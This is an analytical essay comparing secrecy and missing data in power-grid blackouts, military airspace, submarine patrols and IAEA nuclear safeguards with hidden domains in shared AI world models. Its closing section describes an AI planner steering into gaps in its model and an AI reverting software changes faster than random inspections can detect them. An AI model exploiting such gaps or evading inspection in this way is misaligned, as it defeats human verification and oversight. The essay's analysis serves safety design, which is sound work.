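On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line that carried power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. It had tripped in July without causing a cascade. This time, much of its power shifted to a lower-voltage network to the north, owned by the Imperial Irrigation District, a California utility. Two overloaded transformers there disconnected within 40 seconds. More equipment then disconnected, and within 11 minutes about 2.7 million customers had lost power, including all those in the San Diego area. A "customer" is usually one electricity meter, so the number of people affected was higher.

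The district's 92-kilovolt network ran parallel to two major transmission corridors, much as the hidden node joins A and B in the example. The other affected operators all left it out of their next-day studies, so they didn't foresee that losing the big line would overload the transformers. They didn't count it as part of the bulk grid, although earlier studies had shown that it mattered. FERC and NERC concluded that the cascade might not have happened if operators had studied and monitored these facilities.

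The district knew equally little about its neighbours. It could see only one or two nodes beyond its border, and its real-time program represented everything further away as an imaginary generator at the end of each connecting line. Its study for that day used a model of peak summer conditions, which included over 1,000 megawatts more generation in the area than was available. More than 600 of those megawatts belonged to power stations in Mexico that had shut down for maintenance. The model showed 1,118 megawatts on the line that later failed, but the line was carrying 1,391.

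Secrecy accounts for part of this. Arizona Public Service, which owned the line, said it had trouble getting information about generator outages from other operators because of concerns about markets and tariffs. Operators submitted their planned outages to a system run by the regional coordinator, but they couldn't see one another's entries. The coordinator had also drafted a common nondisclosure agreement so that operators could share data, but fewer than 30 of about 100 organisations had signed it when FERC and NERC were finishing their report, months after the blackout.

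Many of the other failures were careless:

- The Mexican outage was on the California grid operator's public website, but the irrigation district hadn't put it into its model.
- From April to October, the district ran its next-day study no more than twice a week on average, and on other days it reused old results.
- Arizona Public Service had software for checking possible failures in real time, but it wasn't working.
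- The regional coordinator had the two transformers in its model but hadn't marked them for monitoring.
- Nobody, including its owner, had studied how an automatic scheme for cutting San Diego off from the north would affect the wider grid.

Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, the district's own program calculated that losing one transformer would overload the other enough to disconnect it. The program had no audible alarm, and the operator hadn't opened the right display. Better data from Arizona would have shown the district what could start the cascade, but the district already had enough information to start extra generation and relieve the transformers.

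A declared interface could have helped the neighbours. The district knew that its relays would disconnect each transformer at 127% of its normal rating, so it could have worked out how much extra power its network could safely take and declared that limit without sharing a map of the network. But it would have had to keep the limit up to date, and its record with the daily studies suggests that it might not have.

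### Texas, 2021

In February 2021, grid operators in Texas lacked information about who depended on their power. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes how cold and ice caused 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states to shut down, lose output or fail to start. For more than two days, the Texas grid operator was short an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half its record winter demand. To stop the grid from collapsing, operators in the region disconnected customers in the largest controlled power cut in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages.

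Some of the customers that operators cut off were producing fuel for power stations. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation of preliminary findings, reports that most of the surveyed gas production and processing sites were neither identified as critical nor otherwise protected from disconnection. Cutting their power reduced the supply of gas to power stations, which prolonged the electricity shortage that the cuts were meant to relieve. For example, if a hypothetical processing plant uses 5 megawatts and supplies the gas for 200 megawatts of generation, an operator who disconnects it could lose far more power than the cut saves.

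The weather did much of the damage directly, by freezing power stations and gas equipment. FERC found that the power cuts contributed to the fall in gas production, but did not determine by how much. Many gas sites weren't on any list of critical customers, and the storm was also knocking out their power.

This failure was an omission in the sense used for world models. Gas sites affect the electricity supply, so they lie inside the cone of influence of any specification about keeping the power on. An AI controller that treated them as ordinary customers could pass every check and still make the shortage worse. The finding concerns unregistered sites, not companies that refused to describe their equipment. To protect a site, an operator needs to know that it is critical and which circuit supplies it, but not how it works. Military owners might still object, because a list of critical sites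 is also a list of targets. But a base kept off the list for secrecy would risk losing power in an emergency.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. A 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes in its final report, which ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the following March. Power Magazine's summary of the report, *Anatomy of a Blackout*, identifies voltage control as the central problem.

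Power stations can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. As the voltage rose that day, protective equipment disconnected solar and wind plants. Those plants then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves for controlling voltage could have prevented the cascade.

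The panel also found gaps comparable to those in the American cases. Many plants had protection settings that didn't match the requirements, according to the slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Some disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The requirements were in effect a declared interface, and an operator who modelled the plants from them would have wrongly predicted that the plants would stay connected.

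Small rooftop solar systems caused a different problem. Neither the transmission operators nor the local distribution companies could monitor or control most of them. Data from two inverter manufacturers later showed that many had disconnected as the voltage rose. Together, these disconnections added noticeably to the imbalance. The operators lacked this information because nobody had arranged to collect it, not because the systems' owners were keeping it secret.

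Deliberate withholding did affect the investigation. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter to the Spanish government, warned of possible delays because other Spanish companies, mainly generators and distributors, were reluctant to hand over data, citing a legal duty of confidentiality. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data strictly confidential and asked the government to help. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the panel also couldn't get data on the disconnection of certain generators because their owners said they didn't record such events.

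The panel has since recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that future investigators don't have to negotiate access case by case. The American investigators of 2011 had an easier time. They sent about 500 data requests, received more than 20 gigabytes of data, visited control rooms and took depositions. Rival states sharing a world model would have no common regulator with such powers, so they would have to agree in advance what each owner records and who may see it after an accident.

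### Sealed models of inverters

About half an hour before the Iberian blackout, the grid began to oscillate about 0.6 times a second. In slides for a Cambridge presentation, Bialek (2026) attributes this to malfunctioning controls at an unnamed solar plant. A second oscillation of a kind well known in Europe followed. Operators damped both, but their measures raised the voltage, which helped create the conditions for the collapse.

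Solar plants, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. An inverter's response to a disturbance depends largely on its software. Traditional generators have standard structures and well-known parameters, as *FedAvgIm* (2026) points out, whereas inverter makers treat their control methods as trade secrets. *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters* (2026) says that detailed models are unavailable in all practical industrial cases.

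Manufacturers typically supply a compiled program instead. A grid operator can run it in a simulation to see how the inverter responds, but can't read the control method inside. The program is more informative than the naval base's declared limit because the operator can test it in any situation it can think of, but a finite number of tests doesn't cover everything the device might do. Anyone who can run the program can also learn some of what it hides. *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology*, for example, is about building physically meaningful substitutes from such protected models.

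An **impedance scan** measures the inverter from outside, so it requires no knowledge of the software. The engineer applies a small voltage disturbance at one frequency, records the resulting current, and repeats this across a wide range of frequencies. The ratio of current to voltage at each frequency ω is the admittance Y(ω). If the grid has impedance Z(ω), a voltage disturbance v produces a current Y(ω)·v, which changes the voltage by a further Z(ω)·Y(ω)·v. Roughly, oscillations grow if this further change is in step with the original disturbance and larger than it. For the usual three-phase equipment, Y(ω) is a 2 × 2 matrix, because a disturbance in one component of the voltage can affect both components of the current.

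To use this test, someone still has to know the impedance of the surrounding grid. **Passivity** avoids that. A passive device never feeds energy into a disturbance, which means that at every frequency

Y(ω) + Y(ω)* ⪰ 0.

The star stands for the conjugate transpose, and ⪰ 0 means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For a single number, the condition is that the real part isn't negative. If every device and every line is passive, nothing in the grid can supply the energy for a growing oscillation. Each manufacturer can check its own product privately, much as each owner in assume-guarantee reasoning proves its own part. Because no manufacturer's promise depends on anyone else's, this also avoids circular reasoning, in which two promises each hold only if the other does.

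Real inverters may fail this strict test, so researchers have looked for more flexible versions. In *Dynamic Passivity Multipliers for Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates of Converter-Dominated Grids* (2026), all parties first agree on a common factor that multiplies every admittance. Each device then passes or fails based on its own admittance and that factor, and each line has a similar test. *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices* (2026) shows that scans of a real device in a laboratory, or of the manufacturer's compiled program, are enough for a certificate of this kind.

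Passing such a test is sufficient for stability against small disturbances, but not necessary. If an inverter's admittance has a real part of −0.2 at some frequency and everything else at the connection contributes +0.5, the total is +0.3. The grid absorbs the disturbance, but the inverter still fails the test. A test that lets owners keep details confidential can therefore exclude equipment that would have been safe.

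### What the outside tests miss

An impedance scan describes how an inverter responds to small disturbances around one operating point, which is a particular combination of conditions such as power output and voltage. The response can change when the sun goes in or the grid weakens, so engineers must repeat the scan for many operating points. They also need the right kind of model. *Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* (Bürgel, Valverde and Hug, 2026) compared detailed simulations, which follow rapid changes in voltage and current, with simpler ones based on averages. The simpler models were valid only at low frequencies, so an operator who scanned one of them could miss a fast oscillation.

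Large disturbances are harder still. *Stability Analysis in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026), a review, describes attempts to fit partly known models to an inverter's large-scale behaviour, but says that combining small and large disturbances is even more difficult with measured data than with a full model. Scans and Kron reduction both accurately describe how current responds to voltage while the equipment stays connected, but neither includes the threshold at which it disconnects. The cascade in Spain spread as equipment reached those thresholds and disconnected, so even perfect scans would not have revealed it.

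A sealed model can include protection settings, but outsiders must trust that the settings match the real plant. The American record gives little reason for that trust. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) counts more than 15,000 megawatts of generation lost unexpectedly in major events since 2016. The industry's planning studies had predicted none of these losses.

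### What grid rules require owners to disclose

American rules are moving towards more disclosure. FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023) ordered NERC to write standards on sharing data, validating models, studying the grid and setting performance requirements for inverters. FERC approved the first of them in February 2025, according to ESIG's *June 24 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025), the notes of a forum run by an association of grid engineers. One covers recording what a plant does during a disturbance, and another covers checking its performance after an event. These standards deal with how a plant behaves at its connection to the grid, and an owner can meet them without publishing its control software.

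According to slides from a NERC workshop in June 2025, only a few areas of the United States were collecting the most detailed kind of simulation model when new plants applied to connect. In May 2025, NERC had issued its highest level of alert, which set out "essential actions" to strengthen minimum technical requirements and planners' studies. Some grid codes already regulate behaviour directly by requiring inverters to be passive over specified frequency ranges, as *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) reports. A compliant inverter can still feed an oscillation at frequencies outside those ranges.

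Most of the bad data has causes other than trade secrets. When NERC asked plant owners in 2024 for information about their inverter models, so few replied that it had to extend the deadline by two months, according to its *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report*. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, a summary by MRO, the reliability organisation for the American Midwest, attributes many of the problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour.

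Secrecy and carelessness need different remedies. A manufacturer that has a good model but wants to keep it secret can supply it as a compiled program, or provide a passivity certificate instead. Neither helps if the owner later changes a relay setting and forgets to update the model, and a sealed model makes that mistake harder for others to notice. A recorder at the connection, like the meter on the navy's cable, can catch errors from either cause, but only after a disturbance large enough to show whether the equipment behaves as described.

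## Military exemptions in airspace, at sea and in nuclear safeguards

Much of the data missing from grid models was left out through neglect, whereas armed forces withhold information on purpose, often with a right to do so under treaties and regulations. Aviation, submarine operations and nuclear inspection have all managed for decades without information that militaries keep secret.

| Arrangement | What stays hidden | What the owner declares | What others can rely on | What they lose |
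|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed airspace | activity inside the zone | edges, altitudes and hours | safety outside, if the zone is big enough | use of the zone |
| Military flights that don't broadcast | position, except from radar | "due regard" for civil aircraft | separation by controllers with radar | cockpit alerts that need broadcasts |
| Assigned waters | positions within an area | which navy may use which area | no collisions between navies that take part | protection from other navies |
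| Enrichment plant measured from outside | the centrifuge hall | uranium in and out | large losses of declared uranium will show | any limit on how far the plant enriches |
| The same plant with surprise visits | centrifuge design | also the pipework, at short notice | a fair chance of catching high enrichment | certainty between visits |
| Naval reactor fuel | the reactor and its use | total quantity and composition | a known amount is outside inspection | knowledge of where it is and what it is for |

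### Closed airspace

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, does not apply to "state aircraft", those used in military, customs or police service. In return, governments promise "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. This is a very weak declared interface because it specifies no distance, altitude or warning time, so nobody could calculate a risk from it, and because each government judges for itself whether it has kept the promise.

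Closed zones are more useful. A state may close part of its airspace for military reasons, and it publishes the zone's edges, altitudes and hours. Airlines don't need to know whether the zone contains missiles, drones or nothing. This is the extreme form of coarse-graining, because it merges every possible activity into the single state "keep out". The state can also hide when the zone is unused by keeping it closed, though airlines then fly further than they need to.

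Flying around a closed zone is safe only if nothing dangerous leaves it. In July 2014, Ukraine closed the airspace over its eastern war zone up to 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was at 33,000 feet when a missile that could reach much higher destroyed it, killing all 298 people aboard. Another 160 airliners crossed the area that day before Ukraine closed the rest of the airspace. All of these flights stayed above the declared limit, but it was too low to protect them. Ukraine didn't control the launcher, which international investigators traced to a Russian army brigade. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely before the crash.

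### The 2025 collision over Washington

Military aircraft also fly outside closed zones, among airliners. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. Other pilots see those broadcasts only if their aircraft has a receiver, called ADS-B In, which the rules don't require. The rules also exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions from broadcasting.

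On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter that was not broadcasting collided with an American Airlines jet half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, completed its investigation a year later. The board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), reproduced the report's analysis for Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

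The board concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. The helicopter's transponder was still answering radar signals, so the controller could see its position and speed. A broadcast would not have appreciably changed when the controller received the conflict alert. The jet had no ADS-B In, so a broadcast wouldn't have given its pilots a better warning either. Their older collision-avoidance system warned them of traffic about 20 seconds before the impact, but it gave no instruction to climb or descend because it suppresses such instructions below 900 feet during a descent.

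The board mainly blamed the design of the airspace. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the probable cause begins with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. A helicopter flying over the riverbank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet had only about 75 feet of separation from a jet on that approach. Controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, even at night against a background of city lights. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, oversight and risk management.

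The board did criticise the secrecy as a wider hazard, because Army procedures stopped crews from switching on the broadcast in flight and so made military aircraft less visible to systems that use it. In a simulation, an alerting system based on ADS-B would have first warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. Systems like this work best when every aircraft broadcasts all the time. The exemption made no difference in 2025 partly because the jet lacked the equipment to use a broadcast.

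It is also unclear how far secrecy explains why the helicopter was not broadcasting. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) attributes this to security concerns, and the military did regard the flight path as sensitive. But about eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to a mode that should have started the broadcast, and it failed because the settings were wrong. There was no record of the helicopter broadcasting at any time since the Army fitted the transponder in April 2023, and investigators found wrong settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion. An exemption makes such a fault easy to miss because outsiders can't tell whether a helicopter has deliberately stopped broadcasting or has a faulty transponder. The board recommended checking every transponder of this kind at least once a year.

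People misunderstood the published helicopter routes even though nothing about them was secret. Three pilots from the battalion told investigators they had assumed the altitude limits would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes to do that and had not allowed for altimeter errors. Of 523 helicopter flights investigators analysed, 260 exceeded the route's altitude limits at some point, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. Whoever declares an interface has to state what it guarantees, and with what margin for error, or readers may assume guarantees it doesn't provide.

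Pooled data could have exposed the danger earlier. Radar records from January 2018 to February 2025 show 348 occasions when helicopters on two of the routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. The FAA had not used those records to look for close encounters, and the Army took no part in the national programme for sharing safety data.

An aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position can still protect others if it takes responsibility for avoiding them. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could show the jet's broadcasts, and a simulation indicated that they would have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision. The pilots probably weren't looking at the tablets, and couldn't have heard the alert over the noise. In another simulation, a built-in system that sounded alerts in the crew's headsets reduced the risk of a near miss by more than half. Neither system requires the helicopter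 to reveal its position.

By mid-November 2026, according to Funk, Congress had agreed to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft but had not settled the military provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement on 7 December, though the bill is not yet law. Under the agreement, routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive. Government auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, which would disclose very little about any single mission and make it harder for agencies to return to using the exemption routinely.

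### Submarines that cannot see each other

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles depend on keeping their location secret, even from allies. In early February 2009, two such submarines, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, collided at low speed under the Atlantic. Nobody was hurt, and both returned to port with damage. France first announced that its submarine had hit a submerged object, probably a shipping container. Ten days later, the two governments confirmed that the submarines had hit each other.

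The two submarines' positions were not independent. The nuclear engineer John Large pointed out at the time that navies all look for deep, quiet water at a similar distance from home. A model that placed the submarines at random across the Atlantic would have left this out and made a collision look almost impossible. If two submarines favour the same twentieth of a patrol region, they are twenty times as likely to meet as the random model predicts. Neither navy could correct the estimate without knowing something about the other's habits.

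NATO navies reduce this risk by having an authority assign each submarine an area, which may move along a planned route, and keep the others out. If the areas never overlap and every captain stays inside, those submarines cannot collide, and nobody has to reveal a position within an area. France was outside NATO's integrated military command in 2009 and did not share its missile submarines' patrol areas. After the collision, its defence minister, Hervé Morin, suggested that the two countries could think about their patrol zones.

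Assigning waters to a navy reveals something about where it patrols. If a region is divided into four equal areas and a rival learns which one belongs to the navy, it has only a quarter of the region to search. The navy could reserve two areas and use only one, which would double the rival's search area but leave less ocean for others. It could also test privately whether two planned patrols overlap, as satellite operators can do with orbits, although a "yes" would reveal something about where the patrols are.

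Captains have a strong motive to stay in their areas, because a collision could sink both submarines. This motive matters because a navy can't easily check where another's submarine has been. But these arrangements exist between allies. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union regulated how ships and aircraft behaved near one another but didn't divide up the ocean for submerged submarines. American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and 1993.

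### Measuring an enrichment plant from outside

Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent for a shared world model, because rival states rely on them and inspectors have to account for possible cheating. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, which was hardest to do at enrichment plants.

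Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power stations usually has 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. An enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in thousands of centrifuges, linked by pipes into groups called cascades. Owners keep the centrifuge design secret because competitors could copy it and because it could help another country build a bomb. For years, therefore, outsiders could see very little of what happened inside the cascade halls.

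Inspectors could still measure what went in and what came out. Let F be the mass of uranium fed into the plant, P the enriched product and W the leftover "tails". If x stands for the share of uranium-235 in each, then over a period in which the amount inside the plant doesn't change,

F = P + W and x_F·F = x_P·P + x_W·W.

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium containing 0.711% uranium-235, or 7,110 kilograms. It produces 111 tonnes of product at 4% and leaves 889 tonnes of tails at 0.3%. The product contains 4,443 kilograms of uranium-235 and the tails contain 2,667, which add up to the amount that went in. If somebody removes a few tonnes of product, the total falls short of 7,110 kilograms.

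Smaller losses are harder to detect. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. If the operator secretly made that much from the declared uranium and removed it, 0.35% of the uranium-235 would be missing. Measurement error is typically 0.2% of the year's throughput, or 14 kilograms, so the shortfall would look suspicious but could be due to chance.

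Undeclared uranium is the bigger problem. Suppose the operator brings in 6.1 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium through a hidden connection, enriches it to 90%, and removes the tails and 28 kilograms of product, which contain a full significant quantity. The declared figures still balance because all the undeclared material has left the plant. With an ideal arrangement of centrifuges, this would take less than 1% of the plant's yearly capacity.

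The measurements fail here because enrichment changes the concentration of uranium-235 without changing the number of uranium-235 atoms. A balance at the boundary shows whether declared atoms have gone missing, but it doesn't limit what the plant does with undeclared atoms or how far it enriches uranium.

### Surprise visits to the centrifuge hall

Inspectors therefore needed some access to the hall. Walker (2017) reports in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes over access to sensitive areas delayed an agreed approach for more than a decade. Six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) worked one out with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, between 1980 and 1983.

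Under "limited frequency unannounced access", inspectors may ask to enter an enrichment plant's cascade hall without warning, between about 4 and 12 times a year depending on the plant's size, and the operator must admit them within two hours. They follow an agreed route and look for pipework that doesn't match the declared design, such as an extra point for feeding or removing gas. The two-hour limit gives the operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild the pipework.

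If visits are timed at random, an inspector could arrive on any day of the year, even with only a few visits. Suppose an operator needs 30 days to alter the pipes, enrich the uranium and put everything back, and that an inspector who arrives during those days would notice. Four random visits a year would have a 29% chance of catching the operator, and twelve would have a 64% chance. The operator could make the change less visible by using fewer centrifuges, but it would then need longer, giving inspectors more chances to arrive during the work.

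Later techniques made it harder to hide what had happened between visits. Since the 1990s, inspectors have wiped surfaces with cloths and analysed the microscopic particles, which can show how far a plant has enriched uranium. Newer instruments can measure enrichment continuously in the pipes that carry gas out of the cascades, but not in undeclared pipes. INL, a US national laboratory, advises designers to plan for safeguards at the earliest stage, because adding them to a finished plant is costly.

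Access of this kind worked in Iran in January 2023, when IAEA inspectors made an unannounced visit to the underground plant at Fordow and found two cascades connected in a substantially different way from what Iran had declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran said the particles came from unintended fluctuations. Checking the balance of declared uranium would probably have revealed neither the new connections nor the brief peak in enrichment.

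A similar compromise might work for a hidden domain in an AI model. An owner could keep its equipment secret but let inspectors check at random that the connections match the declaration. In the port city, inspectors could look for a second cable into the naval base. But the centrifuge owners took more than a decade to reach their compromise, even though they shared a commercial interest in expanding nuclear power and a political interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

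### The exemption for submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but it doesn't forbid nuclear-powered submarines. Some of these run on weapons-grade uranium. Inspecting their fuel in the normal way could reveal the reactor's design, or when the submarine is in port. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, deals with this problem by letting a state withdraw fuel from safeguards under certain conditions:

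1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity and promises not to use the material in nuclear weapons or other explosives during that time.
2. The two agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

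The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. Under the clause, the agency neither approves the military activity nor receives classified knowledge of it.

The IAEA knows how much uranium enters the exempt domain and what kind, but it can't follow the uranium inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) identifies points that an arrangement would have to settle, including when the fuel leaves safeguards, what the state reports and when routine inspection resumes. The size of the hidden domain depends on when the fuel leaves safeguards. An exemption that began at the enrichment plant would cover fuel factories and transport, while one that began when the reactor went into the hull would cover little besides the submarine.

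No country has yet used the clause. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987 but cancelled it two years later.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to the clause is that a state could withdraw uranium from safeguards for a submarine, build a bomb with some of it and keep the bomb secret until it was ready. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, warns that the programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its inspections. He puts the uranium involved at several thousand kilograms, some of it enriched to between 93% and 97.3%. Each tonne at 93% contains 37 significant quantities.

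Australia and its AUKUS partners, Britain and the United States, reply that the exemption is part of the original bargain. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners to the IAEA* (2025) cites the clause as evidence that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. InDepthNews adds that a state has to negotiate with the IAEA to use the clause. The partners have said that Australia will receive complete, welded reactor units that need no refuelling, and will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To make a bomb, it would have to cut open a reactor and process the fuel in facilities it doesn't have.

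The welded unit resolves much of the technical concern, because it seals thousands of kilograms of uranium inside a few heavy objects that inspectors can count. But Australia is an unusual buyer, and a country that makes its own fuel would have both the material and the facilities to process it. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors, and any terms Australia obtains could become a model for other countries.

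Even an honest final count would be uncertain, because a reactor destroys part of its fuel. It splits about one gram of uranium-235 for each megawatt-day of heat, so a submarine reactor that averaged 30 megawatts over 30 years would split about 330 kilograms. If the navy kept the submarine's movements secret, so that inspectors knew the average power only to within 10%, they couldn't account for about 33 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by measuring the spent fuel, perhaps behind an information barrier like those designed for warheads, but only after decades without a check.

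China objects mainly to the way decisions are being made. After holding a workshop in Vienna in April 2025, it issued a summary to promote an intergovernmental discussion of AUKUS and of any use of the clause. The IAEA circulated the summary as *Chair's Summary* (2025). The AUKUS partners want Australia and the IAEA to work out the details before sending the arrangement to the agency's Board of Governors. China and the partners disagree about who may accept a declaration when most of the states it affects will never see the information behind it. A consortium that shared a world model would face the same dispute.

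### Australia and Brazil in late 2026

Neither country appears to have a finished arrangement. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement by Australia's mission in Vienna, reports that talks with the IAEA were still under way in June 2026, after a further round in March. The talks covered the new facilities and the "material balance area", the zone where inspectors account for nuclear material. Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. It promises that the IAEA will be able to confirm that no declared material is diverted, no declared facilities are misused, and there are no undeclared materials or activities.

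Those promises go well beyond the clause's minimum, under which the IAEA would learn only the fuel's total quantity and composition while it was in use. The negotiators have yet to show how inspectors could confirm the first promise for fuel inside a submarine at sea.

Meanwhile, inspectors have been working outside the future exemption, visiting relevant locations and taking environmental samples. The European Union welcomed the information Australia had provided in EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025). The dispute continues, however. In FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain replied under yet another Board agenda item about the transfer of nuclear material to Australia.

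Brazil is negotiating under a differently worded safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina. Article 13 provides for "special procedures" while a submarine or prototype is using the nuclear material. In a paper published by the United Nations, Brazil describes these as procedures for *applying* safeguards, whereas Australia's clause suspends them. Brazil's wording leaves more room for some form of checking while the fuel is in use. But Brazil is designing and building its own reactor and fuel, so its arrangement also has to deal with sites that Australia won't have.

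Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start discussions, according to a report by the agency's Director General (IAEA, 2024). NTI, an American non-profit that tracks weapons programmes, lists the negotiations as continuing. The submarine has no near deadline that would force an agreement. Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time* reports that Brazil's navy has spent close to 40 billion reais on the programme since 2008 and needed an extra billion in 2026 to avoid disruption.

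South Korea, which is planning nuclear submarines, has now joined the states waiting to use the exemption. *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that the head of the IAEA welcomed the country's commitment to non-proliferation in November 2026. The drafters finished the exemption clause in the early 1970s, and no state has tested it in the more than fifty years since. An exemption can look settled in writing and still take years to become a procedure that other states accept.

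### Where the comparison with an AI system fails

Pilots and captains are trying to avoid a collision, so a gap in their information hurts them only when they run into it by accident. An AI planner's search tends to lead it into gaps in its model. Suppose one plan in 10,000 does harm inside a hidden domain. A person who picked a plan at random would almost never choose a harmful one, but a planner that considers 50,000 independent candidates has a 99% chance of including at least one, which may have the highest score. Airlines did something a little like this over Ukraine in 2014, when the shortest permitted route passed just above the closed zone.

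Safeguards allow for an opponent who searches for gaps, but a plant operator does this slowly because it has to move pipes, people and tonnes of gas. That is why two hours' notice doesn't ruin an inspection. An AI system that had altered software inside a hidden network might change it back in seconds. Random visits would catch it only if the change left a trace, and no trace in software lasts as well as uranium particles on a wall.

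The other difference is that influence isn't conserved the way nuclear material is. Uranium atoms can't multiply inside a centrifuge hall, so measurements at the boundary put an upper limit on what can come out, provided that inspectors know every opening. Electrical energy is also conserved, so a meter on the port city's cable puts an upper limit on the average power the base can take from the city. But a false report a few hundred bytes long could send a whole fleet to sea, so the size of a message doesn't indicate the size of the response. Information is also easy to copy, so someone counting messages in and out of the base would find nothing missing after a leak.

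Safeguards are therefore more useful for policies that send power or materials through a hidden domain than for policies that could change what its commanders believe. They are least useful for a limit on the total risk of war, one of the promises that nobody can certify when forces are hidden. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can build its inspections around 25 kilograms, but nobody knows how much influence it takes to start a war.
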